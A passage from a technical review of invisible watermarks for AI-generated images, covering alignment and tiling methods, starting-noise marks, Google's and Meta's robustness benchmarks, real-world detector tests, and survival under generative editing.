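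SyncSeal adds a second faint mark on top of the first. Its extractor estimates where the four corners of the received picture were in the original. For example, if someone has kept only the right half of an image, the top left corner of the received picture was originally at the middle of the top edge. Four such points are enough to calculate any combination of cropping, rotation, flipping and change of perspective. A program then moves the picture back into place, and the first mark's extractor reads that mark.

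After a 50% crop, the estimated corners were about 7 pixels off on average. This may explain why MBRS hardly improved, if its extractor needs nearly exact positions. In the worst case, a strong change of perspective combined with halved contrast, the corners were 90 pixels off. The second mark, which is used for alignment, also has to be invisible. Fernandez and colleagues use a just-noticeable-difference map for it, so it too lies mainly in textured areas.

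To prepare for particular crops, *Made to Measure* (2026) writes the same message into a 512 by 512 image three times: over the whole picture, over the central 384 by 384 pixels, and over the central 256 by 256. A centred crop to half the area leaves only the innermost copy intact. That copy takes up 71% of the cropped picture's width, and the extractor finds it by trying different scales. An off-centre crop could easily cut through all three copies.

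### Repeated tiles

NAWE, which Chaban and colleagues published in September 2026, covers the whole image with copies of one small tile. The tile carries the message, and the spacing of the copies shows how the image has changed.

In the main version, the embedder adds 16 check bits to a 48-bit message, encrypts these 64 bits, and expands them to 256 with a polar code, a type of error-correcting code. It then adds 68 synchronisation bits, which the extractor can regenerate from the secret key. The 324 bits in total fill a square tile of 18 by 18 cells, each slightly brighter or darker depending on its bit. Each cell is 2 by 2 pixels, so a tile is 36 pixels wide and a 512 by 512 image has room for about 200 tiles. A perceptual mask makes the tiles fainter in smooth areas, but every part of the image carries some of the pattern.

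The extractor reads the message in five steps.

1. It subtracts a denoised copy of the image, which leaves the mark and whatever the denoiser missed of the picture.
2. It compares this remainder $w$ with shifted copies of itself by calculating the autocorrelation,

$$R(\Delta)=\sum_r w(r)\,w(r+\Delta),$$

where $r$ runs over the pixels and $\Delta$ is the shift. When the shift matches the distance between two tiles, their patterns line up and $R$ has a peak.
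3. From the positions of the peaks, it works out the scale, rotation and slant of the image, and undoes them.
4. It averages all the tiles. The mark is the same in each, so it stays, while unrelated noise shrinks with the square root of their number, by a factor of about 14 for 200 tiles.
5. It uses the synchronisation bits to find where the tile begins and which way up it is, then decodes the message and tests the check bits.

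In an unedited image, the nearest peaks are 36 pixels to the side and 36 pixels up or down. Shrinking the image to 75% of its width and height brings these peaks to 27 pixels away. Rotating it by 10° as well moves the side peak to about 26.6 pixels across and 4.7 pixels up or down. Cropping doesn't move the peaks, because the distance between tiles stays the same. It changes only where the first tile begins, which the extractor finds in the fifth step.

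If the check bits don't agree, the extractor tries another alignment, up to a set limit. A random word passes the 16-bit check about once in 65,536 tries, so a long search would cause false alarms here too.

Chaban and colleagues tested NAWE on 100 photographs with 34 kinds of edit at various strengths, 156 settings in all. They compared it with four neural watermarks, all at a PSNR of 40 dB. NAWE had the lowest average error rates for geometric edits and for colour and brightness changes. It recovered the message almost perfectly after flips and shifts, and made few errors after rotation and resizing. Perspective changes were harder because they make the distance between tiles vary across the picture.

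NAWE did worse than the other methods under blur, denoising and added noise. Blur and denoising remove the fine detail that carries the mark. The extractor's own denoiser was also trained on only one simple kind of noise, so it is worse at separating the mark from a filtered image.

The comparison favours NAWE in one respect, because its main version uses three quarters of its coded bits for redundancy, while Pixel Seal carries 256 bits without an error-correcting code. Chaban and colleagues kept each system's own payload and coding, so the results compare complete systems and don't isolate the benefit of tiling.

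### Coarser cells

In the smaller test that compared denoisers, Chaban and colleagues also varied the cell size. The share of wrong bits rose from 7% with cells of 2 by 2 pixels to about 15% with single-pixel cells. Cells of 4 by 4 pixels reduced errors more than almost any other change.

This is probably because shrinking and other edits preserve broad patterns better than fine ones, as described earlier. The number of pixels per bit doesn't explain it, because every coded bit still gets about 800 pixels. Cells of 4 by 4 pixels make the tile 72 pixels wide, so only about 50 tiles fit into the image, but each cell has four times as many pixels.

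Broad patterns are also easier to see, so the larger cells might lose some of their advantage in a test at equal visibility instead of equal PSNR.

### How much a crop removes

Perfect alignment can't recover tiles that a crop has removed. The table applies the ratio formula from the first section, assuming a ratio of 3 for the whole image and that all tiles are equally easy to read.

| Part of the image kept | Tiles left | Ratio | Coded bits read correctly |
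|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 202 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 101 | 2.1 | 98% |
| 25% | 51 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.95 | 83% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.67 | 75% |

The error-correcting code can repair the first few rows. But a code that sends four bits for every bit of data can't reliably correct errors in more than about a quarter of the bits it sends, even in theory, and a 256-bit code does somewhat worse. In this example, the message would therefore become unreadable when between a tenth and a twentieth of the picture is left. A shorter message would survive heavier cropping, since halving the message has the same effect on the ratio as doubling the area.

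The tiles in a real image aren't equal, because the strength of the mark and the host interference both vary, so how much of the mark survives a crop depends on which part of the image remains as well as on its size. But unlike the edge-adaptive messages described earlier, the mark isn't confined to one patch of gravel that a single cut could remove.

### Reading the message at every pixel

Watermark Anything is designed for images in which only a part carries the mark, for instance because someone has pasted a generated figure into a photograph. Its extractor produces 33 numbers for every pixel. One estimates whether the pixel carries a mark, and the other 32 estimate the bits of the message. The program then averages the message estimates over the pixels that seem to be marked:

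$$\hat{m}_k = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D} y_{i,k} > 0.5,$$

where $D$ is the set of those pixels and $y_{i,k}$ is the estimate of bit $k$ at pixel $i$.

A decoder reads the mark much more accurately if it can identify the unmarked pixels and leave them out. Suppose a simple decoder has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 when the whole image is marked, and 90% of the image is then replaced with unmarked material. If the decoder still adds up every pixel, it gets a tenth of the signal and all of the noise, so the ratio falls to 0.3 and it reads 62% of the bits correctly. If it adds up only the marked pixels, it avoids the noise from the rest, so the ratio falls only to 0.95 and it reads 83% correctly.

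To teach the extractor where the mark is, Sander and colleagues trained it on images that combined randomly shaped pieces of marked images with the unmarked originals. They then cropped, rotated or compressed these combined images. When only a tenth of a 256 by 256 image was marked, about 6,500 pixels, the trained extractor recovered 31 of the 32 bits on average.

In a harder test, they kept only the upper left quarter of the image, with a tenth of it marked, and enlarged it to the image's original size. This left about 1,600 of the marked pixels, and the extractor recovered about 25 bits. As with the 32-bit fingerprints discussed earlier, a 25-bit match is weak evidence on its own. The separate estimate of which pixels are marked helps, but by default the program flags an image only if more than 7% of its pixels seem to be marked.

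The extractor can also tell apart several messages in one image. Sander and colleagues put five different messages into five areas, each a tenth of the image, and recovered over 95% of the bits after flipping the image and changing its contrast. The method failed when they also applied JPEG compression.

The payload is small because every small area has to carry the whole message. Sander and colleagues found it difficult to train the system for more than 32 bits. Reading locally also doesn't solve rotation. In Fernandez and colleagues' test, Watermark Anything read 99% of the bits after a 50% crop but did no better than chance after a 30° rotation. It read all of them when SyncSeal was used to turn the image back.

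### Marks in the starting noise

A watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise can't follow an edge map, because the picture doesn't exist yet when the mark is added. A program reads the mark through inversion, which means running the generation process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the noise it came from.

Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*. They take the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes it as a sum of waves, and write a pattern of rings around its centre. Rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a ring looks the same after any rotation. The detector checks the estimated noise for the rings. Finding them shows that a mark is present, but they don't encode a message.

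*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) embeds a 256-bit payload in Stable Diffusion's starting noise. For a 512 by 512 image, that noise consists of 16,384 numbers, enough for 64 copies of each bit. The program encrypts the copies so they look random, then uses each encrypted bit to set the sign of one number. As with PRC in the first section, nobody without the key can tell the result from ordinary noise. After inversion, the extractor decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. Even if only 60% of the signs came back correctly, the vote would get about 95% of the bits right.

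A larger payload leaves fewer copies for the vote. The table shows bit accuracy without edits and averaged over nine edits, including JPEG compression, blur and noise.

| Payload | Copies of each bit | No edit | Average over edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 256 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 256 bits | 64 | 99.99% | 97.2% |
| 1,024 bits | 16 | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| 4,096 bits | 4 | 94.1% | 73.0% |

Each copy of the mark has a fixed position in the noise, so the extractor still depends on positions in the image. Gowal and colleagues note that the tests of Gaussian Shading left out rotations and flips, and Fernandez and colleagues list it among the methods affected by fake cropping. Qian, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorMark* that rotating the image by 5° reduced Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy to 57%.

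Tree-Ring is also less robust to cropping than its design suggests. Fernandez and colleagues detected it in only 1% of images after a 50% crop, at a false positive rate of 1%. With SyncSeal, they detected it in 72%.

Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, argue that the problem is in the method itself. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that inversion doesn't preserve the symmetries that make the rings useful and can amplify small changes to the pixels. They recommend adding marks to the finished image instead. But their limit on amplification is for the worst case, and the results for Gaussian Shading show that many ordinary edits do far less damage.

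An extractor can at least correct for rotation. Qian and colleagues found that rotating a picture rotates the estimated noise by nearly the same angle. They put a known pattern into the central sixteenth of the noise, measure how far it has turned, and rotate the picture back before reading the payload. This raised Gaussian Shading's accuracy after a 5° rotation from 57% to 97.5%, and it worked about as well at 60°. The method would not by itself correct an off-centre crop, which moves the pattern away from where the extractor looks for it.

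Inversion is also slow, because the extractor has to run the image generator backwards for perhaps 10 to 50 steps. Gowal and colleagues list this as a drawback of such marks, since they expect platforms to check images far more often than generators create them. They also wanted one watermark for all of Google's models, whereas a mark in the starting noise is tied to a particular generator.

### WaveMark

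WaveMark (Cao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) puts 31 copies of a 64-bit message into the starting noise. It applies a wavelet transform, which separates the noise into coarser and finer variation, then spreads the copies over both. The secret key determines where each copy goes. If an edit damages mainly the fine variation, the coarser copies may still be readable.

For each copy, the program adds or subtracts four numbers in a pattern set by the key, then halves the total. The size of the result, ignoring its sign, is 0 for one bit value and about 2.24 for the other. Suppose the four numbers are 0.8, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.2, and the key says to subtract the second and add the rest. The total is 2.6 and half of that is 1.3, so the program adjusts the four numbers until the size of the result is 0 or about 2.24, depending on the bit. After inversion, the extractor checks whether the size of each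 copy's result is above or below 1.12, then takes a majority vote among the 31 copies.

In tests of 100 images each, WaveMark's bit accuracy was 100% after blur, 99.94% after JPEG compression, 99.75% after a 50% crop and 98.84% with added noise. Gaussian Shading did about as well on these edits while carrying a larger payload. WaveMark mainly did better against some deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

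In the cropping test, the researchers filled the missing area with black, so the rest of the picture stayed in place. A majority vote among the 31 copies can easily handle that. If 16 copies become random and each of the other 15 is right 90% of the time, the majority is still right more than 99% of the time. But when a person crops a picture and a website enlarges what is left, all the copies move. WaveMark has no step for finding them again, and the published tests include neither this kind of crop nor rotation.

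## How well do current watermarks survive everyday compression and editing?

Nearly all current watermarks remain readable after ordinary JPEG compression. Cropping, rotation and other spatial edits still defeat many of them, mostly because of the alignment problems described in the previous section. Google and Meta have each published a large comparison, and in each one the company's own watermark did best overall. Independent tests of publicly available detectors are fewer and much smaller.

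### Google's test on photographs

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs, resized to 512 by 512 pixels. They applied 30 kinds of edit in six groups: colour changes, noise, overlaid text and logos, loss of quality (such as compression), spatial edits, and combinations of edits. They chose edits that anyone can make on a phone or in a social media app, at strengths that leave the subject of the picture recognisable. The earlier standard benchmark for such comparisons was WAVES (2024), which they say left out several kinds of noise.

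They tested each edit at a random strength and again at its most severe setting. Each watermark had a single detection threshold for all the edits, since in practice the edits made to an image are unknown. They set this threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked images at the severe settings. The table shows the share of marked images that each detector found.

| Method | Payload | All edits | Quality loss | Spatial edits | Combinations, most severe |
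|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 bits | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 98% |
| Watermark Anything | 32 bits | 91% | 99.97% | 84% | 56% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 89% | 99.99% | 68% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 bits | 79% | 100% | 41% | 21% |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 bits | 79% | 99% | 56% | 28% |
| StegaStamp | 100 bits | 72% | 100% | 25% | 27% |
| InvisMark | 100 bits | 70% | 90% | 61% | 7% |
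| TrustMark-P | 100 bits | 66% | 98% | 38% | 4% |

(All columns except the last use random strengths.)

Quality loss did little harm to detection. Even at the most severe settings, five of the eight detectors found more than 99% of marked images, and the weakest, InvisMark, found 76%. Spatial edits caused most of the difference between methods. TrustMark-Q found every marked image after quality loss but fewer than half after spatial edits.

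The last column may matter most in practice, because a picture that circulates online often goes through several edits. For example, someone might screenshot, crop and brighten it before a platform compresses it. Only SynthID-O performed well under severe combinations of edits.

Watermarks can be easier to detect after the strongest edits than after milder ones. Watermark Anything detected its watermark in 81% of images after colour changes of random strength and in 84% after the strongest changes. Gowal and colleagues warn that neural networks may handle a small rotation worse than a quarter turn, so a test that uses only strong edits can miss weaknesses.

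### Finding the mark and reading it

SynthID-O has one output for whether a mark is present and others for the payload's bits. After the most severe combinations, it detected the mark in 98% of images but read only 89% of the bits correctly, or about 14 wrong out of 136. When Gowal and colleagues instead detected the mark by counting matching bits, the detection rate fell to 92%.

A detector can therefore often tell that a picture carries the mark even when it can't read the payload. This matters when several companies share a watermark and the payload records which of them made the picture. The published figures don't include error correction, which would recover some payloads but leave fewer bits for the message.

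Two things may have helped SynthID-O. The edits come from a list that Google drew up while developing SynthID, so its networks may have trained on similar edits. The main test also used images of 512 by 512 pixels, the size SynthID-O works at, whereas most of the other networks work at 256 by 256. But SynthID-O led by about 11 percentage points even when the photographs kept their original sizes, which averaged 469 by 387 pixels. A stronger mark can't easily explain the lead either, because Google's raters also found SynthID-O's mark the least visible.

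As explained in the first section, a false positive rate of 0.1% is too lenient for a large platform. A stricter threshold would lower the detection rates, probably most for methods whose marked images score close to the current one.

### Meta's test on generated images

Souček and colleagues tested Pixel Seal and eight other watermarks on 1,000 images from Meta's generator, at 1280 by 1280 pixels. The table shows bit accuracy.

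| Method | Payload | After compression | After geometric edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 bits | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| InvisMark | 94 bits | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Watermark Anything | 32 bits | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 bits | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| TrustMark-P | 100 bits | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| CIN | 30 bits | 1.00 | 0.52 |
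| MBRS | 256 bits | 1.00 | 0.52 |

(InvisMark has 100 bits, but six of them never change.)

Much as in Google's test, nearly all the bits remained readable after compression, but several methods did little better than guessing after geometric edits. CIN and MBRS, which were trained with simulated cropping, lost almost all of the watermark.

The strength of the evidence for a watermark depends on the length of its payload as well as on bit accuracy. Souček and colleagues therefore also calculated the chance that an unmarked image would match the payload equally well. They averaged the negative base-10 logarithm of this chance, so a score of 9 means one in a billion. InvisMark and Watermark Anything both read 77% of bits correctly after geometric edits, but InvisMark scored 14.8 and Watermark Anything only 4.7, because InvisMark's payload is about three times as long.

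TrustMark-Q's average bit accuracy of 0.67 probably reflects a mark that is either easy to read or lost, depending on the edit, rather than one that is weak in every image. If TrustMark-Q had read 67 of the 100 bits in every image, its score would have been about 3.4, but the reported score is 9.4. Both figures fit if it read about a third of the edited images almost perfectly and the rest no better than chance. This agrees with the SyncSeal tests in the previous section, where TrustMark read every bit after a flip and did no better than guessing after a 30° rotation.

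The hardest test combined a crop to half the area, a brightness setting of 0.5 and JPEG compression at quality 40. InvisMark's bit accuracy was slightly higher than Pixel Seal's, but Pixel Seal's longer payload gave it a score of 50.3, compared with 22.1 for InvisMark. Which did better depends on whether a user needs to recover every bit or only needs strong evidence that the mark is there.

### Why the two tables can't be merged

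The two tables can't be combined into a single ranking, because SynthID-O's 99.98% is a share of images and Pixel Seal's 0.95 is a share of bits. A method that reads 95% of its bits correctly in every image could detect its mark in all of them.

Neither Google's test nor Meta's includes both SynthID-O and Pixel Seal. Google published its comparison before Pixel Seal appeared, and Meta tested only publicly available watermarks, which excluded SynthID-O. They also used different images and sets of edits, and neither company made the watermarks equally visible before comparing them.

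The choice of score alone can change a result a lot. In Google's test, Watermark Anything came second on spatial edits, at 84%, when scored by its own estimate of how much of the image carries a mark. When Gowal and colleagues instead counted matching payload bits, as they did for most other methods, Watermark Anything fell to 58%, behind Video Seal 1.0 and InvisMark. Its position was similar in Meta's test, which also used payload bits.

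Image size also has a large effect. When Gowal and colleagues edited the images at the size each network works with, Watermark Anything's overall detection rate fell from 91% to 82%, and Video Seal 0.0's fell from 79% to 65%. SynthID-O's rate stayed at 99.98%.

Despite these differences, both tests show that compression is no longer the main problem for the better watermarks and that TrustMark is weak against spatial edits. The exact ranking of the methods is much less certain.

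### Combining watermarks to meet a stated need

If one watermark survives compression and another survives cropping, a designer could put both into the same image. *Made to Measure* (October 2026) describes TAILOR, a system that chooses such combinations automatically. The user specifies which edits the mark must survive, how many false positives are acceptable, how close the marked image must be to the original, and how long marking and reading may take.

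TAILOR can use the watermarks TrustMark, Video Seal and VINE, the last of which is designed to withstand AI-based editing. Its researchers first measured how each performs at different strengths and how much each damages the others. A solver, a program that searches for settings that meet a list of conditions, then chooses the watermarks, their strengths and their order. It can also include a step that realigns the image before reading. TAILOR then tests its choice on the user's own images and reports failure if no combination passes.

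All the chosen watermarks carry the same 100-bit payload, and the detector accepts an image if any of them matches well enough. Extra attempts to read the payload make accidental matches more likely, so the detector divides the permitted false positive rate among the attempts. This raises the threshold only slightly. For a limit of one in a million, it rises from 74 matching bits with one attempt to 76 with ten.

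Extra marks lower image quality. A version that always used all three averaged a PSNR of 39.0 dB, compared with 41.1 dB for TAILOR, on the requests that both could meet.

The researchers tried 7,321 requests, in five groups. The table shows how many of the requests each method met in three of them.

| Method | Compression, noise and similar edits | Geometric edits | Broad range of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
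| TrustMark | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Video Seal | 28% | 50% | 3% |
| VINE | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| TrustMark with realignment | 100% | 95% | 12% |
| One watermark, chosen and tuned for each request | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| TAILOR | 100% | 100% | 98% |

A method meets a request only if its mark survives every edit on the list and stays within all the other limits, so one difficult edit is enough to fail a whole request. TrustMark may therefore survive some geometric edits despite its 0%, and Video Seal may usually survive compression despite its 28%.

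TAILOR met 96% of requests on average across all five groups, but a single well-chosen watermark was enough for every request in the first two groups. Combining watermarks helped mainly when the user wanted protection against a broad range of threats. The percentages depend on which requests the researchers wrote, and the researchers describe edits outside their 20 test settings as an open problem.

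The realignment result is more useful for understanding why marks fail. Adding realignment raised TrustMark's success on geometric requests from 0% to 95%, and its average PSNR fell by less than 1 dB. As in the SyncSeal tests, much of the mark must still have been present in the edited images. (Some versions of the realignment step also change how the program embeds the mark, so better reading may not explain the whole gain.)

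### Does it matter that marks sit along edges?

Pixel Seal and Watermark Anything both put more of their marks in busy areas, and both kept at least 98% of their bits readable after compression. A watermark can therefore favour edges and texture and still survive JPEG compression, even though this approach didn't protect the secret messages discussed earlier.

However, the results don't suggest that placing a mark along edges makes it more robust. Souček and colleagues describe InvisMark's changes as small and not well confined to edges, yet InvisMark did about as well as Pixel Seal after compression and the combined edits. Pixel Seal and Watermark Anything use similar maps, but their results differ by 18 percentage points after geometric edits. Training and the reader's design seem to matter more than where the mark is placed.

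SynthID-O's results can't settle the question because Google has published few details of how the system works. Removing the map from Pixel Seal is a more direct test, but as described earlier, doing so also made the whole mark stronger.

Most failures after spatial edits probably have little to do with where the mark is placed. A rotation moves a mark in the sky as far as one along the roofline, and a watermark reader that can't undo the rotation will lose both. Cropping is different, because a mark concentrated along edges loses most of its strength if only the sky remains. The two companies' tables average over all crops, so they don't show how often this happens.

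### Tests outside the laboratory

Journalists and researchers can test a company's watermark only if the company lets them use its detector. The publication Indicator checked thirteen companies and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them.

In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 pictures from Muse Image, Meta's new image generator. According to the story in GDN Online, the detector verified all 40 originals. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 22 of them (55%). With such a small sample, the true miss rate for crops like these could easily be anywhere between 40% and 70%.

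Meta's website says the detector can identify the company's images even after cropping. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. Heavy crops are not unusual. Cutting a widescreen picture (16:9) down to an upright one for a phone (9:16), at the same height, keeps only 32% of it. The University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (2026) quotes Siwei Lyu from the Reuters story. Lyu, who had not evaluated Meta's tool, said that cropping, resizing and heavy compression can all weaken such marks, depending on their design.

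The watermark in Muse Image pictures is called Content Seal. Meta's open-source research collection, Meta Seal, includes Pixel Seal, but the similar names don't establish that Content Seal and Pixel Seal are the same system. Reuters tested Meta's product, so its result is little evidence for or against the figures in the Pixel Seal paper. Even if the two systems were the same, the product might use a stricter threshold, or the crops in the Reuters test might have been heavier than the paper's crop to half the area.

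SynthID has a mixed record. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, reports that SynthID's detector missed a Google AI image in a photograph of a screen. This is a harsh test because the camera captures the picture at an angle, records the screen's pixel grid and any reflections, and then compresses the result. EBU Spotlight also warns that heavy compression, filters or edits could hide the mark, and that the same limits apply to OpenAI's detector because OpenAI now uses SynthID too.

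A screenshot does much less damage, because it copies the displayed pixels directly, although the display may have resized them. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* advises people who check a screenshot to crop it tightly around the picture. The rest of the screen carries no mark and can only make detection harder. In one case, SynthID exposed a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of it and shared it on several platforms. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* presents this as proof of the mark's durability. The case shows that a mark can survive such treatment, but not how often, because a fake that has lost its mark is unlikely to make the news for that reason.

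*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested a larger sample of 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X, along with 200 pictures that were not AI-generated. OpenAI's detector found SynthID in 36 of the AI pictures and none of the others. All the signed origin records were gone because X removes them on upload.

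The 18% detection rate does not measure how often the watermark survives, because most of the pictures never had one. OpenAI was still introducing it, and the first marked pictures in the collection date from 25 April 2026. But the 36 pictures do show that the watermark can survive posting on X when the signed record does not. Finding no false positives among 200 pictures is reassuring but weak evidence, since that result would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 1%.

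The way a company reports the result can also cause errors. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted, and got a different answer in each of three tests, first that the picture contained signs of Google's AI tools, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it. A detector that makes the same calculation on the same pixels should give the same score each time, so the contradictions may have come from the chatbot rather than the watermark, unless the uploaded copies differed. Google has since given its SynthID detector a full public release, on 7 October (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

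## Do watermarks survive editing by generative models?

Some watermarks survive, but it depends on the watermark, the editing model and how much of the picture the model redraws. Compression and resizing discard some of a picture's fine detail, whereas a generative model replaces detail with new detail. A patch of gravel can therefore look as sharp as before even though almost every pixel has changed.

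Many of these models work in the latent space described earlier. Stable Diffusion's latent description has four numbers for each 8 by 8 block of pixels, which contains 192 brightness values in a colour image. Four numbers can roughly record that a block shows grey gravel, but not the exact brightness of every speck. When the model turns the description back into pixels, it fills in plausible new specks, so a watermark that changed the brightness of the old ones by plus or minus 1 is unlikely to reappear.

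People use generative models on existing pictures in three main ways:

- In inpainting, the model redraws one region, for example to remove a person from a photograph.
- In editing by instruction, the user types a request such as "make it winter", and the model produces a new version of the whole picture.
- In regeneration, the model draws the whole picture again without a request for any change.

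### VINE and its benchmark

*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces W-Bench, a benchmark that covers all three, as well as turning a picture into a short video. The paper tests eleven earlier watermarks and two versions of a new one, VINE, on 512 by 512 pixel photographs. The table shows the share of marked images detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%. InstructPix2Pix and UltraEdit are editing models.

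| Method | PSNR | Instruction, InstructPix2Pix | Instruction, UltraEdit | One region, UltraEdit | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE-R | 37.3 dB | 97% | 87% | 99.96% | 36% |
| VINE-B | 40.5 dB | 96% | 81% | 99.6% | 25% |
| StegaStamp | 29.7 dB | 94% | 51% | 99% | 31% |
| SepMark | 35.5 dB | 88% | 52% | 93% | 9% |
| MBRS | 27.4 dB | 84% | 8% | 99.6% | 14% |
| TrustMark | 41.3 dB | 78% | 43% | 77% | 40% |

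The two UltraEdit columns come from the same model. The detector found MBRS in nearly every image when the model redrew one region, covering between 10% and 60% of the picture, and left the rest unchanged, but in only 8% of images when it redrew the whole picture.

StegaStamp did much worse than VINE-R after UltraEdit instructions, even though its average squared change is about six times as large, so strength alone doesn't explain VINE's advantage. VINE-R's training included edits by InstructPix2Pix, so its results with UltraEdit are more informative than its results with InstructPix2Pix.

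### Broad patterns survive better than fine ones

To test what editing removes, Lu and colleagues added patterns to 1,000 images by strengthening a ring of broad, medium or fine waves in each image's Fourier transform. They edited each image with and without the pattern and compared the results. The broad patterns largely survived, while the medium and fine ones mostly disappeared. They suggest that image generators learn mainly to get the content and layout right, and smooth away fine patterns in the process.

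JPEG compression didn't have this effect in their test, although it stores fine detail less precisely than broad shapes. This is probably because JPEG keeps any wave strong enough to survive rounding, whereas a generative model may redraw even a strong one. Making a fine mark stronger should therefore help more against compression than against generative editing.

An editing model works in many steps, and calculating a gradient through all of them during training takes too much memory. Lu and colleagues used blur as a stand-in because some kinds remove the same frequencies as editing and need very little computation. Adding blur to the training of a simple embedder raised detection from 64% to 81% after InstructPix2Pix and from 33% to 62% after UltraEdit. The mark also became stronger, lowering the PSNR from 38.2 to 35.9 dB, which may explain part of the gain.

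Building the embedder from SDXL-Turbo, a pretrained model that generates an image in a single step, recovered the lost quality. The resulting version is called VINE-B. Further training on real InstructPix2Pix edits produced VINE-R, which is more robust but changes the image more.

A perceptual mask controls where a watermark is strong, but doesn't by itself determine how broad or fine the pattern is. A fine pattern will probably disappear during editing wherever it lies, but a broad one can survive even if it is strongest along an edge such as a roofline. Textured areas therefore lose one of their advantages, because editing models redraw the fine patterns that people are least likely to notice there.

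### Results with a newer editor

VINE did much worse in tests with a newer model, FLUX.1 Kontext, in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table shows detection at a more lenient false positive rate of 1%.

| Pictures | Typical instruction | VINE | TrustMark | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | Change the type of room | 24% | 16% | 18% |
| Churches | Turn it into a gothic cathedral | 42% | 42% | 34% |
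| Everyday scenes | Change the style or lighting, add a butterfly | 65% | 61% | 75% |

Each figure comes from only 30 test images, edited with two instructions each, so small differences between figures are unreliable. The bedroom and church edits also replace much of the scene, which is a harsher change than adding a butterfly. But the choice of editor clearly matters, because the same three watermarks survived an older editor, DiffusionCLIP, in at least 95% of bedroom and church images.

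Wu and colleagues then tried to recover the lost marks by retraining the VINE and TrustMark readers on edited pictures. Even after training on 3,200 edits, the readers detected the mark in at most 23% of new bedroom edits. Wu and colleagues conclude that the edit had erased the information, in which case no reader could recover it. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, since a different reader might have detected more marks.

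Wu and colleagues' alternative, SafeMark, changes the editor instead. They trained FLUX.1 Kontext to make nearly the same edits while keeping the watermark readable, and detection rose to between 98% and 100%. The new editor also preserved random messages not used in training, with 92% to 99% of bits correct, and at most 1.1% of edited unmarked pictures triggered the detector, so it wasn't stamping one fixed message on every picture. However, SafeMark only helps if the company running the editor chooses to use it, and they trained a separate version for each watermark.

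### Redrawing one region

Inpainting is supposed to leave most of the picture unchanged. Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026) found in *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* that whether it therefore does less harm to a watermark depends on how the software handles the rest of the picture. They put a watermark in one region of each image, then replaced or redrew another region chosen at random. The table shows the results for MaskWM, the system from *Mask Image Watermarking*. As in Meta's test, a score of 3 means a match this good would happen by chance once in a thousand tries.

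| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| Paste part of another picture into the region | 9 to 16 |
| Redraw the region with Stable Diffusion | Close to 0 |
| Redraw the region, then restore all other pixels | 15 to 17 |

(The ranges cover different amounts of overlap between the edited and marked regions.)

The inpainting program passed the whole picture through the model, so it also changed pixels outside the chosen region. Even when the two regions didn't touch, the average score was only about 0.35. Copying the original pixels back kept the mark readable, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that marks survive well when the rest of the picture stays unchanged.

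Yao and colleagues also sorted these images by how many edges the marked region contained. MaskWM's bit accuracy was 56% in the smoothest fifth and 50%, no better than guessing, in the fifth with the most edges. This is consistent with the model redrawing busy areas more heavily. But even the smoothest fifth had an average score of only 1.5, so moving the mark into smooth areas wouldn't have preserved it.

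### Of-SemWat

Restoring the other pixels isn't enough if the redrawn region carries part of the mark. In *OF-SemWat*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2025) deal with this by spreading every bit over the whole image. Their payload is a 200-character description of the image, which takes 1,000 bits at 5 bits per character.

1. A turbo code, a strong type of error correction, adds redundancy to the message.
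2. The embedder spreads each coded bit over 128 waves of medium fineness, chosen with a secret key. It adjusts the strength for how easily people notice changes to each wave.
3. A mask based on local variance blends the marked picture with the original, so the mark is stronger in busy areas.

Each wave extends across the picture, so losing a fifth of the picture weakens every bit's signal by about a fifth rather than erasing some bits completely. With the simple decoder from the first section, this would lower the ratio from 3 to 2.4 and bit accuracy from 99.9% to 99.2%, which an error-correcting code can easily repair. The mask puts more of the signal in detailed areas, so redrawing a detailed object may remove more of the signal than its area suggests.

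Tondi and colleagues tested the method on 100 AI-generated images and 100 photographs, each with about a million pixels. The table shows the share of wrong bits.

| Edit | AI-generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 25% with the unmarked original | 0% | 0% |
| Redraw 5% with an AI model | 0% | 1.5% |
| Redraw 10% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Redraw 20% | 3.1% | 12.3% |

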